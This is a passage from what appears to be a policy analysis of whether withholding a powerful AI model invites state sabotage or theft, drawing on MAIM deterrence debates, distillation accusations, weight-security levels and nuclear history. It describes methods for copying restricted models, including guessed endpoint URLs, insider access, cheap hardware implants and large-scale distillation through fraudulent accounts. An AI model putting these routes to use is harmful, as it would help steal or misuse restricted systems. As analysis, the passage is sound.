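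*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the stability of such a standoff depends on the breakout time and on how well states can see and sabotage each other's progress. States must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before it breaks out. Suppose a rival needs three weeks to notice a breakout and five more to disable the project. Any breakout shorter than eight weeks then succeeds, even if the rival notices it. A rival that expects to be too late once the model is finished has to act while the model is still in training.

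Different forms of restraint therefore affect the case for sabotage very differently. The last column is an inference from the argument:

| What the developer does | What continues inside the company | Effect on the case for sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a finished model internal | Research with the model, possibly on its successor | None, or stronger because rivals see less |
| Releases the model with refusals | The same research, without the refusals if the developer chooses | Very little |
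| Leaves one skill out of training | General progress, which may bring the skill back | Somewhat weaker |
| Refuses to let AI do research unsupervised | Slower research led by people | Much weaker, if rivals can check |
| Postpones its next large training run | Work on existing models | Weaker, and outsiders may notice the delay |

Barnett and Scher go further and suggest that countries might have to delete models that can automate AI research, because such models could make breakout times very short even with limited computing power.

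### Would the rival know when to attack?

Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that these counts may be poor guides to progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much, and are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones.

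A rival could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Rivals could make the same mistake about a developer that holds back, because they cannot test the model it withholds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency and verification would reduce it. But MIRI argues that using threats of sabotage to obtain transparency is circular, because the state making the threat needs that transparency to know when its rival has crossed the line. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that looks much more like ordinary blackmail.

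The line that would trigger an attack is also vague. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves a little at a time. A developer could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence may not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test the threat. This is a reasonable argument about deterring reckless projects, but it is less helpful to a developer that wants to be left alone, because the developer cannot work out from a vague threat how much restraint would be enough.

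The two sides also disagree about speed. MIRI thinks recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. If they are wrong, states would need to draw the line earlier. MIRI suggests advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. But a developer with a huge data centre would then be over the line, however carefully it used the chips.

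### Would sabotage work?

MIRI expects many attacks to cause only delay, because AI developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it.

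A rival that is close behind may only need to delay the leading project. By ChinaTalk's estimates, a six-month delay would erase most of the American lead, but less than half of the wider gap that would exist if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. By widening the gap, withholding can make a single act of sabotage less useful to the rival but also give it more reason to worry. A country with no serious AI programme would gain little from a delay because it could not use the time to catch up.

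Researchers at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state which halts its own AI development loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. This objection is weaker for partial restraint, because giving up unsupervised AI research sets a developer back much less than losing its data centres. The developer might accept that limit if the rival would really leave the rest of its project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones.

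Sabotage could also start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk such a response. Many people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so an attacker would struggle to present itself as the victim. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ideas about legitimate self-defence will change as governments understand the danger, and that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

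Delaney, who also wrote the IAPS review, puts rough odds on three steps in the argument:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70%.
- Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
- Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

The first two probabilities together imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, and all three about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements about a race to superintelligence, so they provide little direct evidence about a developer that holds back. But they show why restraint has to change what China expects. If restraint halved only the first probability, the implied chance of serious sabotage would fall to 21%.

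### The conflict between security and visibility

A developer that withholds a dangerous model needs strong security to keep it from being stolen. But the same security can hide the evidence that the developer is holding back.

In the earlier example, the evenly split rival waited if it had more than a 25% chance of noticing a breakout in time to attack. Suppose its spies give it a 40% chance, but the developer then tightens its security and the chance falls to 20%. The rival now expects to lose 23 by waiting and 22.5 by attacking, so it attacks, even though the developer has not changed its models or its plans.

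The result is different if the new measures also protect against sabotage. If they lower an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival expects to lose 25 by attacking and 23.5 by waiting, so it waits. Security that keeps out spies but doesn't stop missiles is therefore especially dangerous. Stronger buildings might help, but they take time to build, and a rival could strike before they are ready.

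According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM seems to need security that keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists but still lets rival governments look inside and, if necessary, sabotage the project. IAPS concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

Spies who can see what a model does may also be able to copy it, and AI Frontiers notes how little separates monitoring a rival from stealing its secrets to overtake it. An unsigned comment defending MAIM, posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article, treats weight theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. If that is right, a leak could calm a rival government. It would also defeat the developer's purpose, since the stolen model could spread to the people the developer wanted to keep it from.

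Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if its rivals' perfect security left it no hope of disrupting their projects or stealing their best models.

A better solution would be an agreement that lets rivals observe some things while the weights stay secure. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. They also suggest banning data centres in bunkers or submarines before anyone builds them. Such measures would help a rival spot a large secret training run, but would reveal little about a finished model whose capabilities are restricted by a filter. They would therefore be more useful to a developer that has stopped training than to one that has only stopped selling its models.

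Two RAND proposals from 2026 favour protecting AI projects over keeping them vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and show restraint in using new AI capabilities, and that the United States also hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without limiting the pace of progress.

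Mazarr's plan is a better fit than MAIM for a developer that holds back, because it treats restraint as reassurance and does not require weak security. Its weakness is that Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence about Chinese AI, and if both countries followed the plan, each would hide the information the other most needed.

### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 MIRI asked why states were restricting exports but not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI development. Since then, there has been no publicly confirmed case of a government sabotaging a leading developer to slow its progress. This is weak evidence that none happened, because covert sabotage could look like an ordinary technical failure.

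One explanation, from Mazarr, is that early in 2026 neither side expected a sudden defeat. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual contest, in which using AI well mattered as much as having the best model. American officials thought they were ahead and could stay there. China's security minister sounded more worried by September, when he named Claude Mythos as a danger, but he did not threaten an attack.

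A state's decision to attack may depend more on what it believes about AI than on what the technology can do. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's study of preventive attack, says the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". A developer that explains it is withholding a model because it is too dangerous may therefore persuade a foreign government that AI is powerful enough to justify an attack.

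Iran has openly threatened a leading developer's infrastructure. On 3 April 2026, its Revolutionary Guards released a video that singled out Stargate UAE, a huge data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a spokesman promised "complete and utter annihilation" of regional technology and energy sites with American shareholders if the United States went ahead with strikes on Iranian power plants. La Opinión's *OpenAI en la mira de Irán* (2026) says Iran's list of possible targets included 18 technology firms with American links.

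Iran had already shown that it could hit such targets. Focus' *Іран може "вбити" штучний інтелект* describes missile damage to Amazon data centres in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain and to Oracle sites in Dubai. Two of Amazon's zones in the Emirates failed at once, so many customers' backup systems failed too, and they had to move data out of the Gulf.

These attacks are poor evidence for MAIM, because Iran was retaliating in a war and did not say it wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence. OpenAI could not have removed the threat by withholding a model, since Iran objected to the site's American owners. But the attacks do weaken the objection to MAIM that bombing data centres is unthinkable, at least during a war and outside a nuclear power's territory.

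The United Arab Emirates responded by making its project harder to destroy. In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cited six unnamed people who said the country was quietly revising its plans for the five-gigawatt site. A network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). RT en Español's *OpenAI suspende proyecto de servidores de IA* (2026) reported that OpenAI had suspended a server project in the Middle East, but RT is a Russian state outlet and weak evidence for this. Dispersal is close to what Mazarr recommends for the United States. It protects the computers from Iran, but it may also make them harder for other countries to monitor.

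Iran's security chief also warned that US-owned data centres in the Middle East would be targets if the war resumed, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. Stephen's *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026) reports that in late November Iran claimed attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. Such a threat depends on how much money Americans have invested in AI, so a developer would not make an attack less tempting by keeping one model off the market.

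## Does a withheld model attract more theft?

Taking a model off the market changes what a rival gains by stealing it, but not how much damage a missile would do to the data centre that holds it. In the earlier example, the rival's gain from theft was 10 when the model was for sale and 40 when it was withheld, which was enough to make theft worthwhile. That example held everything else fixed, but in practice withholding also changes how a rival could copy the model and how well the developer can guard it.

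### Four ways to copy a capability

A rival's easiest way to get a capability is to pay for access, which lets it use the model without owning it. With access, the rival can also distil the model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Distillation can transfer selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to calling the practice "model theft" because the distiller cannot see inside the original model.

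A rival that steals the weights gets the whole model. RAND (2024) lists 38 methods that could contribute to such a theft, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The rival can also target the people who built the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a valuable technique. Hiring a competitor's researcher is usually legal, but bribing one to copy files is not.

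| Route | What the rival gets | Effect of withholding the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying access | Use of the model, within its safeguards | Closes the route, except through approved users |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | Closes it for the withheld model, but not for models still on sale |
| Stealing the weights | The whole model, without external filters | Leaves it open |
| Hiring or bribing staff | Know-how, and perhaps the weights | Leaves it open |

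Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese commentator argued that once companies stop offering their best models publicly, weaker laboratories will be unable to distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates the article, which appeared in Founder Park, a publication for technology entrepreneurs. The article does not suggest stealing the model, so the claim that a determined rival would turn to theft is an inference from the options left without distillation.

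Withholding a model prevents distillation less completely than the article implies. If Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements, as Anthropic says, a rival can still distil some of those improvements from weaker Claude models. Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that distillation was helping China to reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

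### Steal it or build it?

A rival that cannot buy access to a capability has more reason to steal it, but also more reason to build its own. If the rival could soon build the capability anyway, stealing it would only save time.

Suppose the capability is worth 4 units a month to the rival, which would need ten months to build it. A successful theft would gain it 40 units. With the earlier 0.3 chance of success, an attempt is worth 12 and costs 6, so the rival tries. If it needed only three months, a success would gain it 12 and an attempt would be worth 3.6, so it would build the capability instead. Ignoring the money saved on development, an attempt breaks even when the rival is five months from building the capability itself. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. With these invented values, theft would stop being worthwhile for them after one to seven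 months.

Companies probably have more to lose from stealing a model than states do. A company wants to sell what it has stolen, which gives investigators a product to examine and governments a target for sanctions. An intelligence agency can use a stolen model in secret. If the damage from being caught raised a company's loss from an attempt from 6 to 15, even the company that was ten months behind would do better to build its own model than to try to steal one.

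The technology newsletter Interconnected, whose author had recently visited most of China's leading laboratories, expects them to build what they need if they lose access to American models. It argues that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI distil those models mainly because they lack good training data. China has few companies that pay engineers and other professionals to produce such data, but starting them would be much easier than making advanced chipmaking machines. Restricting models like Mythos would therefore set the laboratories back only temporarily. The newsletter also suggests that allowing some distillation might help to keep a competitor behind. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

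### How well can a developer guard its weights?

Theft also becomes less attractive if it is unlikely to work. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights according to the attackers each level should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
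| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

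The hardware limits at level 4 rely on the weights being large. Suppose a model is two terabytes and the only connection out of its storage carries one megabyte per second. Copying it would take about 23 days even if the thief used the whole connection, which gives guards time to notice. The same connection could still carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate users.

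In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Those agencies are also vulnerable, since thieves have taken hacking tools from the NSA. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres at that level.

Leading developers appear to be well short of it. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, relays a December 2026 Financial Times story that puts both companies at or just below level 3. The story cites two people familiar with the assessments, and Reuters could not verify it. If the story is right, the companies' defences are not designed to stop a capable state. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more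 investment, and OpenAI replied that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company, as reported there, claimed a particular level.

The companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, says that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. But better security requires higher spending and tighter access to research data, and ProtoThema notes that this could slow development.

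Withholding can make a model easier to guard. RAND points out that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. A developer that keeps a model entirely in-house could disconnect it from the internet and give only a few people access. If that reduced the chance of a successful theft from 0.3 to 0.1, an attempt on the withheld model would be worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, less than its cost of 6, even though the model itself would be more valuable to a thief.

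Selective access gives up much of this advantage because every partner and contractor with access to the model gives attackers another way to reach it, as Anthropic discovered almost immediately.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later.

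This incident is fairly well established, since the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. The group's motives are less certain, though it described itself as curious and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Nobody has suggested that the group obtained the model's weights.

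The clearest evidence that withholding a model attracts intruders comes from a small group that met in a private chat channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models. Its members would have had little reason to break in if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale.

### The suspected Chinese access

The White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos is much less well established. Semafor attributed it to one unnamed person and could not say which organisation was involved, how it gained access, or how the White House knew. The suspicion contributed to the June export order.

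Later reports focused on SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which had joined Project Glasswing in early June. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but affiliates of its parent, SK Group, have large interests in the country. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that the company denied having ties to China. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that officials identified a Korean operator while checking 50 organisations that Anthropic had added to its access list without promptly telling the officials.

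None of this shows that anyone in China used the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated about a 20% chance that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access before the order. SK Telecom had access, but FutureSearch doubts that it counts as China-linked. Suspected Chinese hackers had broken into SK Telecom's systems in a breach discovered in 2025, but the company had the model for only about a week, which left them little time to exploit it. The estimate allows for classified evidence.

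### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials have made more detailed accusations about distillation. In February 2026, before Anthropic withheld Mythos, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

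In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, these four along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had ordered them. States also have their own interest in the technique. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Chinese research on distillation for military use that tries to imitate how Western models reason.

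China's Commerce Ministry rejected the July accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the charges lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models. According to the Reuters report, Chinese officials in private talks that month defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

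The claim that Chinese developers have collected American models' outputs on a large scale seems well supported, since their own research papers describe the practice. Outsiders cannot inspect the internet addresses and payment records used to attribute particular fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on China. How much the developers gained is even less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as quite small for training a language model.

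### Could theft prevent a strike?

A government that steals a capability may no longer feel the need to bomb the developer. One state in the earlier examples puts its chance of losing 100 at 0.25. For that state, a strike with an even chance of success is worth 12.5 and costs 10. If a stolen copy halved the possible loss, because the state could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software, a strike would then be worth only 6.25 and the state would not attack.

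Theft is also the better option to try first. A successful theft gains the state 40 and cuts its expected loss by 12.5, so an attempt with a 0.3 chance of success is worth 15.75, against the 6 the state spends on it. If the developer improves its security until that chance is only 0.05, an attempt is worth about 2.6 and the state gives up on theft. A strike is still worthwhile, so the state strikes instead. However, the state would probably lose far more than 10 by striking a nuclear power. In that case, better security would prevent the theft without provoking a strike.

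A stolen copy gives less reassurance if the state fears the developer's future models. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had an outdated model by June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. The thief would also need many chips to run the model at the developer's scale. Theft therefore seems most likely to replace a strike when the state fears a particular capability, such as hacking, and least likely when it fears a growing lead.

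Theft can also create a new danger, because the victim's government then faces a rival with the same offensive capability and may retaliate or consider a preventive attack. The June export order shows that even an unproven suspicion of Chinese access can help provoke a drastic response, although that order restricted an American company.

### Targeted because withheld, or because valuable?

Developers mostly withhold capabilities that are unusually valuable or dangerous, and thieves would want those anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out tasks independently, which Anthropic was selling to most of the world. The campaign's timing does make it look like a response to withholding, since it allegedly began 15 days after Anthropic announced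 that it was withholding Mythos Preview. During an earlier campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, which fits a search for the best available model better than a reaction to withholding.

These campaigns cannot show whether withholding a model attracts more theft, because developers can only distil models they can query. Even the Claude models on general sale were officially unavailable in China, so the Chinese developers were copying something both valuable and denied to them. If American companies do distil freely downloadable Chinese models, as the Commerce Ministry says, then value alone is enough to attract copying.

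Better evidence would come from a model whose availability changed while its abilities stayed the same. The June order came close to creating these conditions, since at least some customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for only a few weeks. If withholding attracts theft, attempts to reach the weights or recruit insiders should have risen after the cut-off and fallen when access returned, compared with attempts against similar models that stayed on sale. Attempts by companies that had been paying customers would be the most informative, since Chinese companies had no official access to lose.

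Even this test would be hard to interpret. A few weeks is a short time for espionage, and a rival that expected access to return might have waited. The publicity around the order could also have drawn thieves to the models. Anthropic may have records of the attempts it noticed, but RAND warns that the most capable intruders often go undetected for years.

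## What did rivals do when states gave up or shelved weapons?

Developers have withheld powerful AI models for only a few years, which is too short to show how rivals usually respond. States have given up or shelved weapons for much longer, and historians can now read some of the rivals' papers and interview some of their officials.

### Nixon renounces biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain, which had also abandoned such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. They removed a ban on research and on-site inspections from the British draft. Countries signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention,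 in April 1972.

A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme, which Moscow denied until 1992, came to include 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

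Soviet leaders may have disbelieved Nixon, and American intelligence gave them a reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet spies false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

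It is unclear how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both statements could be true if the false reports increased anthrax production within a programme that would have grown anyway. Soviet Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 do not mention the deception, but they begin 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence about what influenced it.

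The Soviet Union may instead have seen a chance to gain an advantage, because its main enemy had just given up its biological weapons and the new treaty had no inspectors. This fits the timing, but it doesn't explain why the programme existed, because the Soviet Union had started it in 1928, when no other country had one. By the 1970s a small group of senior scientists, military staff and arms-industry officials was keeping it going, and they wanted to apply the new techniques of molecular genetics. The most likely explanation seems to be that these people would have pushed for expansion whatever Nixon did, and that the treaty made it easier to keep an advantage once they had it.

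The Soviet Union responded to American restraint by arming in secret. It did not attack, and had little reason to, since the United States no longer had the weapon in question and still had thousands of nuclear weapons. If an AI developer withholds a capability, its rivals could similarly continue developing it or speed up.

The case also shows how a government can undermine a true statement of restraint. If an American company truthfully said that it had never trained a model to attack power grids, a rival would still have to consider what American intelligence agencies were hinting. Restraint also could not take back what was already public. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that American officials had carelessly published technical details of their munitions.

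### States that could build a bomb

Many states have kept the means to make nuclear weapons without building them, which political scientists call *nuclear latency*. The hardest step in building a bomb is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so researchers usually count a state as latent once it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. Japan, for example, can do both but has no nuclear weapons.

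In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) identified 33 countries that have had such plants since the 1940s, at about 250 sites. One test uses pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. It measures how much the similarity of their United Nations votes changed after one of them became latent, compared with similar pairs.

The effect depended on whether the latent state was racing to build a bomb. The rivals' foreign policies became 8% to 12% more similar for at least the next six years if it was not, and 10% to 32% less similar if it was. Fuhrmann also finds that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, while those that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

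Fuhrmann's finding is the best statistical evidence that restraint can matter even when a dangerous capability remains. However, voting together at the United Nations is very different from deciding not to bomb another country. Fuhrmann also had to classify programmes by what the latent state was doing, whereas a rival acts on what it believes, and even officials of the same government disagree about another country's aims. States that already expected better relations with a neighbour may also have found restraint easier.

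The rivals in the study may not have felt reassured either. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the same book, argues that latency gives a state influence because others fear what it could do. The state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, or to build one and use it. If it is very close to a bomb, it can also leave an attacker unsure whether it already has one. The promise to stay unarmed matters because a threat works only if the other side can avoid punishment by behaving well.

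Mehta and Whitlark also studied latency statistically and were more pessimistic. The chapter quotes their conclusion that latency "by itself provides few security benefits". Fuhrmann replies that earlier studies asked whether latency works instead of when it works, and an average can hide differences between cases. Suppose half of all latent states showed restraint and brought their rivals 10% closer, while the other half raced and pushed theirs 20% further away. The average effect would be a 5% worsening, which neither group experienced.

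Researchers also disagree about how close to a bomb a state should be. Fuhrmann thinks closer is generally better, because an attacker then has less time to prevent retaliation. Tristan Volpe argues that a state can be too close, because nobody will believe its promise to stop there. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), Fuhrmann calls Volpe's argument a useful warning. The warning is especially relevant to AI because a developer might lift a filter in an hour, while even the most advanced latent states would probably need days or weeks to assemble a bomb.

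### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that did not have nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The two clearest exceptions are Israel's strikes on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor suggests that inspections may not keep a developer safe. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under international safeguards meant to stop Iraq from using it to make weapons. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. Begin was worried about how Iraq would use the reactor later, and inspectors could report only on its current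 use.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had a history of violent conflict with the target. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. The target's government also mattered, since every state without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, even though several democracies also explored or built the bomb.

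Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation kept states from attacking. Fuhrmann's own case histories seem to contradict this. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the likely military consequences. India prepared to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called off the raid, partly because officials feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the data include attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. Fear of the consequences may stop a government from attacking but not from planning to.

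An AI developer can't change whether its country has fought the rival or how its country is governed, but it has more influence over how easily one strike could stop its work. Iraq and Syria each had a single main facility when Israel attacked, whereas Iran had at least six important sites.

The most important recent test was Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. Two months earlier, Fuhrmann had written that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was intent on building a bomb, which increased the pressure for a preventive attack. He thought Iran could still deter one if attackers expected some of its centrifuges and enriched uranium to survive.

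The strikes on Iran damaged several facilities but did not establish where its nuclear material was, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026). A second campaign in March 2026 hit deeper and more dispersed sites but still did not establish the material's location. A rival that bombed an AI developer's data centre would probably have the same problem, because it could not know how many copies of the weights were stored elsewhere.

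Iran is only a partial example of restraint. Its leaders had not built a bomb, as far as outsiders knew, but they had been moving closer to one since the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still finds that the states best placed to benefit from latency are Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which few people suspect of racing to build a bomb. All three are also American allies, so it is hard to tell whether their restraint or the United States protects them.

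### Iraq, the state that was not believed

By 2003 Iraq had neither nuclear weapons nor a consistent programme to build them, and the United States invaded largely because it believed otherwise. Iraq could not prove that it had neither, partly because it feared spies in the inspection teams. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, explain why the American government was unwilling to accept the remaining doubt.

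Washington expected an Iraqi bomb to cause a large and sudden shift in power, because it would have made Saddam Hussein's government almost impossible to remove. After the easy victory of 1991, it also expected to win a war easily against an Iraq without nuclear weapons. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made the administration less confident that its intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time, and more afraid that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. The administration began to demand conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed. Inspectors returned after almost four years away, but their results were ambiguous.

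The doubt about Iraq fits the model of secret arming described earlier (Debs and Monteiro 2014, *Known Unknowns*). In that model, a state can attack a rival that is not arming because it cannot tell that rival from one arming in secret.

Debs and Monteiro also explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could have inflicted terrible damage on South Korea with ordinary artillery, and because this already limited what the United States could do, a North Korean bomb would have changed less. The earlier threshold for an attack that is certain to work, c / L, shows the difference. The values here are invented:

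| Target | Cost of attacking (c) | Loss if it gets the bomb (L) | Attack pays if the chance is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
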